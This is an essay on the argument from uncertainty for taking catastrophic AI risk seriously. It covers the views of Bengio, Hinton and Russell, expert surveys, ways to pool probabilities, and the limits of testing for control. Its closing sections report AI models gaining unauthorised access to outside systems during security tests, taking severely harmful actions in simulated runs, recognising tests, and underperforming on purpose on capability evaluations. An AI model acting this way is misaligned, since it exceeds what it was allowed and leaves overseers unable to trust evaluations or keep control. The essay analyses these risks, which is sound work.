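# The argument from uncertainty for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously, as machine learning scientists make it

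## The argument and the scientists who make it

The uncertainty argument is that the possibility of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is reason enough to take precautions, even without a prediction that one will happen. Its premises are that experts disagree about where the technology will lead and that nobody can guarantee people would stay in control of machines smarter than themselves, so nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

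The argument's best-known advocates work in machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and began discussing its catastrophic risks publicly only in 2023. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's most widely used textbook, had by then spent about a decade working on how to control AI.

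Other people who warn about AI make the stronger claim that catastrophe is the expected outcome of building superintelligence, because of a specific causal story such as training that yields goals nobody intended. This confident mechanism argument depends on that story being correct. The uncertainty argument doesn't require a specific story, which makes it easier to accept but harder to turn into a definite policy.

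Superintelligence here means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Bengio abbreviates it as ASI and ranks it above AGI (artificial general intelligence), which roughly matches human experts across cognitive tasks. Both terms describe what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Unwanted behaviour that people can still correct does not meet this definition. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that produced page after page of declarations of love for a journalist and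 advised him to leave his wife. Microsoft had not wanted this behaviour, but it could still intervene, and it limited conversations to five prompts. Bengio and colleagues say loss of control would require a system to have capabilities great enough to undermine human oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions.

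Catastrophe, in this debate, means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future.

### The argument in six steps

Bengio makes the whole argument in the opening paragraphs of his July 2024 blog post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He gives each premise a sentence, though he does not number them.

1. Companies may build AI systems smarter than people, perhaps soon. Bengio writes that "we are racing towards a world with entities that are smarter than humans".
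2. Experts disagree about whether this would end in catastrophe. They "may disagree on the probability of various outcomes", as he puts it.
3. Nobody knows a method that guarantees control. Bengio calls it an indisputable fact that "nobody currently knows how" to make such a system "behave as intended by its developers and not turn against humans".
4. So nobody can rule out catastrophe. He makes this point as a question about the smarter entities: "are we sure they will act towards our well-being?"
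5. The harm would be immense and irreversible. Some risks, and his example is human extinction, would be "so catastrophic if they happened that they require special attention".
6. So governments and developers should take precautions now. Rational decision-making, he says, means "following scientific decision theory, which leads to the precautionary principle".

In the same passage, Bengio sets a higher standard for dismissing the risk than the list alone suggests. He wants special attention for the gravest risks "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal", and he asks for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Someone who merely thinks catastrophe is unlikely has met neither demand. This puts the burden of proof on the people who see no danger, which is a substantial claim that the first four steps don't establish.

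The step about control is also ambiguous. "Nobody knows how" suggests that there is no method, whereas "nobody can guarantee" means only that no method comes with a proof that it works. No engineer can guarantee a bridge in that strict sense. Bengio's wording, "guarantees or strong and clear scientific assurances", allows the kind of assurance a bridge engineer could give.

He made the argument briefly to a Canadian parliamentary committee. "Nobody has a crystal ball," he said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that researchers disagree about the scenarios, some of which are fantastically good and others terrible, and that public policy has to get a clearer view of what is coming while making sure to avoid the catastrophic ones.

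### How they came to it

Bengio described his change of mind in an August 2023 post called *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had done AI research since 1986 and had thought human-level machines were decades to centuries away. He read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and followed its reasoning about misaligned machines, but carried on as before. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, probably without any fundamental change of design. By August 2023 he estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the US Senate that Hinton and Yann LeCun, with whom he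 shared the 2018 Turing Award, had also revised their estimates.

Hinton has a similar regret. In an interview on receiving the Nobel Prize in Physics in December 2024, he said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and wished he had worried sooner. The interview, which the Nobel organisation published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, contains perhaps the purest version of the argument. He thinks anyone who says it will all be fine is crazy, and so is anyone who says the machines will inevitably take over. He says "We really don't know", and that it therefore makes sense to do a lot of basic research now on whether people can stay in control. He was blunter in *Banquet speech*, saying "We have no idea whether we can stay in control."

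Russell told the Senate in July 2023 that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI and that several conceptual breakthroughs were missing. He argued for precautions anyway, citing a precedent from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about it in the *Times* the next morning, went for a walk and conceived the neutron chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is far better to prepare now and find that there was time to spare than to prepare too late.

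People who accept the argument do not share a forecast either. The philosopher Karina Vold signed the 2023 statement urging the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, but told Mannie (2023) of Global News that it was "much more likely that everything's going to be fine". Fortune reported in June 2026 that Hinton puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* quotes him as saying, "My guess is that they will take over". The two statements are compatible, since a takeover need not mean extinction, but the guess is a much stronger claim than "we really don't know". Bengio, the argument's leading exponent, told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to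 a technical solution. If he is right, that research will eventually help to falsify the premise that nobody knows how to guarantee control.

### Colleagues who disagree

In much of the August 2023 post, Bengio tries to explain why rational colleagues who share the same humane values disagree so strongly. He suspects that researchers, himself included, find comfort in reassuring arguments because it is painful to think that their life's work might be destructive. He also draws a comparison with machine learning, where several models can fit the same data equally well and still contradict one another in areas where there is little data. There is similarly little evidence about machines cleverer than people, so competent experts can extrapolate in opposite directions. His remedy is the Bayesian one of giving weight to every view that is consistent with facts and logic, instead of committing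 to a favourite. In his opinion, that rules out both "certainty of upcoming doom" and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction.

Two eminent colleagues, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, call the idea of an AI catastrophe science fiction. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the Google Brain team, sees the warnings as a public relations wave meant to shape regulation. He had told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports the view of LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He gave his reasons in Seoul in October 2026, as recorded in the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park Ji-eun, 2026). He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI reproduces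 knowledge that people have already accumulated, and that developers can tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets.

Ng's charge is about motives, and even if it were right about some companies, it would not refute any of the six steps. LeCun's reasons do address them. His comparison with jets in effect denies that control is an unsolved problem of a new kind, since it implies that engineers will solve it as they solved flight. But aviation became safe partly because investigators could study the crashes, and Bengio objects that society cannot wait for irreversible damage before it changes course. So the dispute depends on whether the early mistakes will be small enough to learn from. LeCun's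 confidence alone does little to weaken the argument, because it only adds to the disagreement among experts. He has to show that he knows something the others do not, and his comparison with jets is much more relevant to that than his remark about having "zero concerns".

### Caution without known odds

Bengio distinguishes two roles to explain how a scientist can consistently say "we don't know" and "act now". Scientists "should avoid making claims we can't support", while decision-makers "ought to act under uncertainty to take precautions". He again gives a nuclear example. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the possibility of a chain reaction at 10% and, cautious about what he asserted, thought that the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard, cautious about the risk, thought that the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and prepare accordingly.

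In the narrow sense of risk, the possible outcomes and their odds are both known, as in roulette. Under deep uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but have no agreed or well-founded probabilities for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes the same distinction and adds a worse condition, ignorance, in which even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Bengio's description of AI fits deep uncertainty at best. He points out that nobody has experience of machines more capable than people, so nobody has statistics on what is safe.

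He turns to the precautionary principle for decisions of this kind. It is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The classic version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible harm to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures against it.

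That rule is modest, since it removes only one excuse for delay, and only where the measure is worth its cost. The 1998 Wingspread conference produced a stronger wording. Some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed there that people should take precautionary measures even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Weak versions of the principle permit action without certainty, while strong versions require such action or shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to proceed. Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty definitions between the two extremes. He thinks no reasonable person could object to the weakest, but warns that the principle can forbid both regulation and inaction. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports critics' objection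 that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on how it is read.

The scientists do not all use the same version of the argument. Hinton's call for basic research needs only a weak one. Bengio goes further when he says that a perfectly coordinated humanity could simply avoid any experiment with "a non-trivial risk of constructing uncontrolled AGI". Russell went further still in 2023. In remarks that The Independent relayed in *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'*, he said that anyone without an answer to how to keep power over more powerful entities should "stop doing the research". Speaking to the Senate, he cited aviation and pharmaceuticals, where providers have to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. But he also conceded that nobody could write down a criterion that would catch only the systems posing an existential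 risk, which would leave developers without a clear standard to meet.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take one of the milder positions. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they graded 19 studies of worrying traits such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious gaps, and they say explicitly that this is not a probability. Their evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it lags behind current ones. They derive from the precautionary principle a duty to look for better evidence, without dismissing the risk or resorting to "short-term alarm". Russell, starting from the same premises, has talked of stopping the research.

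### Facts, inferences and a rule for choice

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims. The claim that companies may soon build superintelligence is a forecast, and the evidence for it is trends in capability and the track record of earlier forecasts, including Rutherford's. Surveys can establish that experts disagree. The claim that nobody knows how to guarantee control is about the state of a technical field, and a single adequately proven method would refute it.

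Step 4, that nobody can rule out catastrophe, is an inference. The questions are whether it follows from disagreement and ignorance, and how much it matters if it does, since "not ruled out" covers both a one in three chance and a one in a billion chance. Step 5 mixes fact with value judgment. Extinction is irreversible by definition, but how to weigh it against the benefits of general-purpose AI, which Russell valued at about 14 quadrillion dollars, depends on what people care about. Step 6, the call for precautions, relies on a rule for making decisions, which no experiment could confirm. The way to test the rule is to apply it to other dangers, including those of the precautions themselves, and see whether a sensible person could accept the results.

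## What follows from the fact that experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. But these two examples show only that some people disagree, which is true of almost any subject. What an outsider should conclude from the disagreement depends on how common each view is and whether the people who hold it have relevant knowledge.

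### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

In January 2024, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran their survey in October 2023 and published it in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research two years later. They invited everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people, or 15%, responded.

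Nearly all respondents were asked about catastrophe twice. For one question, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist some day. They then had to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

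| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

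The median for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI was 10%, twice the 5% median for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general. These medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe and can't be likelier than all the ways together. Different people answered each version of the question, so chance may have played a part, but people often judge an event likelier when the description includes a story of how it would happen. The answers seem sensitive to wording, so the 5% is a rough indication at best.

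In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean answer to the plain extinction question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Many individual respondents were also uncertain. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

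These opinions date from October 2023, and such opinions can change within a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, even though respondents brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, ran it again in 2024. Its *FAQ*, written after the 2023 paper came out in the journal, still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have been published since. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

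In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have moved toward slowing down, but the two questions are too different to measure how many people changed their minds.

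### Why only 3% named it as their main worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had written AI preprints and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of replies. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. In answer to another question, 87% of the researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

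In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction. It may well be, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and is almost certain that fake videos will mislead voters can reasonably name the fake videos as the biggest worry. The open-ended question records only each person's biggest worry, so it doesn't show how likely they think other outcomes are.

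The 2023 respondents answered this way. Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked only seventh by the share who chose "extreme". The same respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome.

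The 3% also depends on how one groups the replies. O'Donovan and colleagues used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, and less if some replies were counted in more than one category. But combining categories also raises the share for concerns about how people use AI, since nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the replies, a minority of respondents worried most about losing control to AI.

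The sample is also weaker than its size suggests. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people in the final analysis are about 4% of those invited. Still, the team fairly complains that probability surveys treat researchers as people with privileged access to the future. A reply of "5%" doesn't show whether the respondent thought about it for a year or for ten seconds.

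The uncertainty argument relies on the claim that informed people do not rule out catastrophe. Answers to the probability question are direct evidence about that claim, even if the numbers are crude. A government deciding where most of its AI staff should work next year would learn more from the open question.

### Other groups, other numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. Its participants included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and conflicts. Grace and colleagues give the medians, shown here beside those of some other groups.

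| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 general existential-risk experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
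| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | about 50% |

The estimates differ partly because people were asked different questions. Only the tournament asked about extinction alone, and the safety leaders were estimating the risk from every cause, including nuclear war. One leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

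Most of the remaining difference probably comes from who attended. People who think the danger is imaginary rarely make a career of AI safety or spend an evening hearing about extinction. The safety leaders' 25% is therefore weak evidence of what a neutral expert would think. Their community is also far from unanimous, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Hinton's personal estimate of 10% to 20% is below the middle of that group and above the AI authors' median.

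The institute later tested whether discussion would close the gap. It brought together 22 people, divided between domain experts who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. They argued and looked for evidence that would change their minds, but neither side moved far towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, but also a major fall in population or very low well-being.

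The sceptics disagree with the worried experts about what happens once powerful AI exists, but they don't seem to expect it any later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These are not the same panels as in 2022, but superforecasters evidently don't need to believe in slow progress to think extinction unlikely.

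### Giving weight to both camps

A minister might have to make a decision when half of a group of equally qualified experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half put it at 20%. These figures are close to those of the two sides in the institute's study. If she works with 0.1%, she is in effect claiming to know that the sceptics are right. She doesn't know that, so she has to give the higher estimate some weight.

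The simplest way is to take the arithmetic mean. If each camp has a 50% chance of being the one to trust, the probability of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% ≈ 10%.

Nearly all of that comes from the worried camp. If the minister trusts the sceptics nine times as much as the others, she still gets about 2%. To get below 1%, she would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics are right.

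Another common rule works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The geometric mean of the two is the square root of their product:

√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 0.016, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

This rule measures disagreement in ratios, so the pooled odds are about sixteen times the sceptics' odds and one sixteenth of the worried camp's. It therefore gives the sceptics' confidence much more weight than the arithmetic mean does.

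Which rule is better depends on the kind of disagreement. The arithmetic mean suits a case in which one camp is roughly right about AI and the other is wrong, but the minister can't tell which. If everyone is instead reading the same evidence with some error, the geometric mean is the better choice. It is also simpler to update when new evidence arrives. If a test result is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, every expert should double their odds, and the pooled odds double as well. With the arithmetic mean, the minister would also have to give more weight to the camp that found the result less surprising. Experts seem to disagree about what kind of thing AI is, which favours the arithmetic mean, but not clearly enough to call 1.6% a mistake.

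Extreme answers distort both rules. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other experts answer, and some of the 2023 respondents did answer 0%. Each 1% of respondents who answer 100% contributes a full percentage point to the arithmetic mean. The median resists extreme answers, but it is useless when experts split into two equal camps, because one extra sceptic would put it at 0.1% and one extra worrier at 20%.

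So the minister's estimate is between 1.6% and 10%, before she considers any arguments about AI. Even the lower figure is about sixteen times the sceptics' estimate. But she reached this range by assuming that both camps deserve equal trust, which critics of the surveys dispute on several grounds.

### Experts in what?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubts most respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause an extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the survey's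 six venues did not include the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspects that junior researchers, who get less email, are more likely to reply.

Mitchell is right that senior people replied less often, but this made little difference to the results. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was somewhat lower, 48%, among people with over twenty years in their field.

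Dietterich's doubt is harder to answer, and other replies in the same survey support it. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the date when machines could take over every occupation at 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The forecast for when high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50% chance also depended on how the question was asked. It was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues asked for the number of years, but 34 when they named years and asked for probabilities.

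The public's estimates are even less stable. In work by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who means one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That's plausible, but nobody has tested whether showing AI researchers those odds would change their estimates.

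Experts also disagree widely about events that are much easier to define than human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 expert panel's forecasts of whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at only 30%, and those can't both be good estimates.

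Neither superforecasters nor machine learning researchers are clearly better judges of catastrophic AI risk. Superforecasters are skilled at turning patchy evidence into probabilities, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody can have a track record on human extinction. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but whether people lose control of AI depends on politics, business and security as much as on algorithms. Not knowing whose judgment is better is a reason to trust every estimate less, including the low ones.

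### Whether one side just hasn't done the reading

People who have studied a question needn't compromise with people who haven't. Field ran a survey to learn whether the dispute about AI is between two such groups. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, two thirds were academics.

The experts' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that people can always switch off a misbehaving machine. The other group saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

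Many of the respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. When Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable agents will pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their final goal is, about 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The contrast was bigger for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

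Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from considered disagreement. Field may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety, so the worry may have come first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They knew less than the others about some standard machine learning, so both groups had gaps in their knowledge.

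Field also gave participants a short text to read, such as an essay by Russell on why AI might not do what people want, but their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one would expect a larger effect if scepticism came mainly from not knowing the arguments.

The larger survey found a similar pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Knowing the subject is associated with somewhat more concern, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap between 0.1% and 20%.

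### How much the headcount is worth

A large crowd of guessers can be accurate even when each member is not, because their errors cancel out. They cancel only if they are independent. AI researchers read the same papers, and in 2023 they had all just watched the arrival of ChatGPT. If every pair of opinions has the same correlation ρ, then n opinions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 2,778 respondents and a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about ten. The 241 language models are an extreme case. Asked the same extinction question, they answered about 10%, but they learned from overlapping collections of human writing, and nobody would count them as 241 more experts.

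Respondents also select themselves, though AI Impacts makes a decent case that this did not produce the 5% median. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and only 10% said they had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had discussed the topic at most a few times, the median was still 5%. But 85% of the people invited never replied, and if their views differ for some reason nobody has measured, the true median could be well above or below 5%.

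Experts would still disagree even if everyone who ignored the survey invitation thought the risk was exactly zero. Nearly 1,600 published AI researchers, about one in twelve of those invited, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so no plausible bias in the sample could turn the results into a consensus that AI is safe. Correlation between researchers' opinions makes the pooled estimate less precise, but it doesn't reduce the number who are worried.

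A view doesn't deserve weight in the average just because many people hold it. Some inventors believe in perpetual motion, but physicists can explain what is wrong with each machine, so they rightly give the inventors' opinion no weight. Someone who wants to dismiss the worried AI researchers needs a similar refutation of their arguments. Without one, disagreement among competent people is a good reason not to act as though the risk were 0.1%. That conclusion is roughly what Bengio needs to support the claim that nobody can rule out catastrophe.

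A minister can't work out from expert disagreement alone whether to plan for a risk of 1.6% or 10%, and the right figure may be lower than both if she has good reason to trust the sceptics far more than their opponents. Disagreement doesn't favour caution by itself, either. The median survey respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, and a minister who gives weight to the worriers must give it to the enthusiasts too. Any case for caution needs the further premise that extinction can't be undone.

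The surveys are perhaps most useful for showing what experts disagree about. Field's two camps differ on whether machines will have goals of their own and whether people could always switch them off. Counting opinions won't answer those questions, because they are about what engineers can do.

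## The claim that nobody knows how to guarantee control

Engineers could keep a powerful AI system under control by aligning it, which means getting it to pursue the objectives its developers intend, or by monitoring and restricting it well enough to control it even if its objectives are wrong. As Uuk and colleagues point out, alignment would therefore be enough for control but isn't strictly necessary. The claim that nobody knows how to guarantee control covers both approaches.

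People on both sides of the debate tend to slide between four versions of that claim:

- Nobody has proved that any method works.
- Nobody knows of a method that works reliably.
- Present methods are failing.
- No method can work.

### Unproved, unreliable, failing or impossible

Bengio mostly asserts that nobody knows of a reliable method for controlling AI. In his July 2024 post, he describes a race towards machines smarter than people "without a reliable method" for keeping their goals compatible with human ones. Lowey (2024), in *AI development is like speeding in a car*, quotes him telling a Montreal conference that "we don't know how to build it so it's going to be safe".

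He sometimes goes further. In the 2024 post he says that people who see no danger cannot offer a method for "demonstrably and satisfyingly controlling even current" general-purpose systems, which comes close to saying that present methods are failing. But he immediately adds that somebody could discover a way to control superintelligence, and he calls for a massive collective effort to find it.

A person can worry about future AI systems without thinking that today's methods are failing. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but says he is still "very worried about alignment in the future".

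Yampolskiy is the main advocate of the view that control is impossible. As Uuk and colleagues describe his argument, no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders", so complete control by command is impossible. This matters little in practice, since no human employee could obey the order either, and companies still employ people. His other argument is more serious. Literal obedience is dangerous, so developers have to let a system interpret what they want. The more freedom they give it to do so, the less they can predict its actions, and he thinks they can't reliably control what they can't predict. But control doesn't require predicting every action. Programmers know that a chess program will make only legal moves, even though nobody can foresee which ones.

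The uncertainty argument needs only the claim that nobody knows of a reliable method of control. A reliable method wouldn't need a formal proof, just as bridges don't. The argument would still hold if every current model behaved perfectly, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. It would be weaker if control were impossible, because there would then be little point in Hinton's call for research on staying in control.

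### How much a clean test record shows

A developer might reply that a method is reliable if the system passes enough tests. The number of tests it would take is easy to work out. Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of a serious failure, and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean record became a surprise, and they usually set the limit at 5%:

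(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of test series of n trials would contain a failure. So after 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The result is only an upper bound, and a system that would never fail gets the same bound after the same number of trials.

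A failure rate of one in a million isn't especially strict for a product with so many users. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week. If each of them used a system once, that rate would mean 700 failures a week. People can tolerate those failures if each one can be corrected afterwards, but even a single permanent loss of control would be unacceptable.

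A large company can run three million trials, but it is much harder to make them representative of the situations a system will meet in use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how Anthropic found this out in 2026. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and later rebuilt parts of the situation as a simulation. The failure rate depends heavily on which trials one counts.

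| Trials | Runs with a serious failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| About 141,000 transcripts of security tests with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 150 simulated runs of Claude Mythos 5 on a task with no permitted solution | 123 | 82% |

None of these is the true failure rate of Claude. In a great many of the 481 million transcripts, nothing could have gone badly wrong. The 82% comes from a simulation in which an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it is probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic had never run a security test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It would have learned little about that case from ordinary trials, even if it had run many millions of them.

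Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem. In another part of the investigation, Anthropic ran twelve scenarios five times each. Those 60 runs provide less evidence than 60 independent trials would, because anything a scenario's designers left out is missing from all five of its runs.

### Testing today's systems to learn about tomorrow's

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models did worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. If a system behaved well only when it recognised a test, three million clean trials would show only how it behaves in tests.

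Uuk and colleagues grade situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". They seem to disagree mostly because their definition includes self-knowledge, which is hard to tell apart from memorised text. A model can spot an artificial test without knowing much about itself.

Anthropic had a related problem when it tested newer models in the rebuilt scenario. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result doesn't show how often they would take such actions in the real world.

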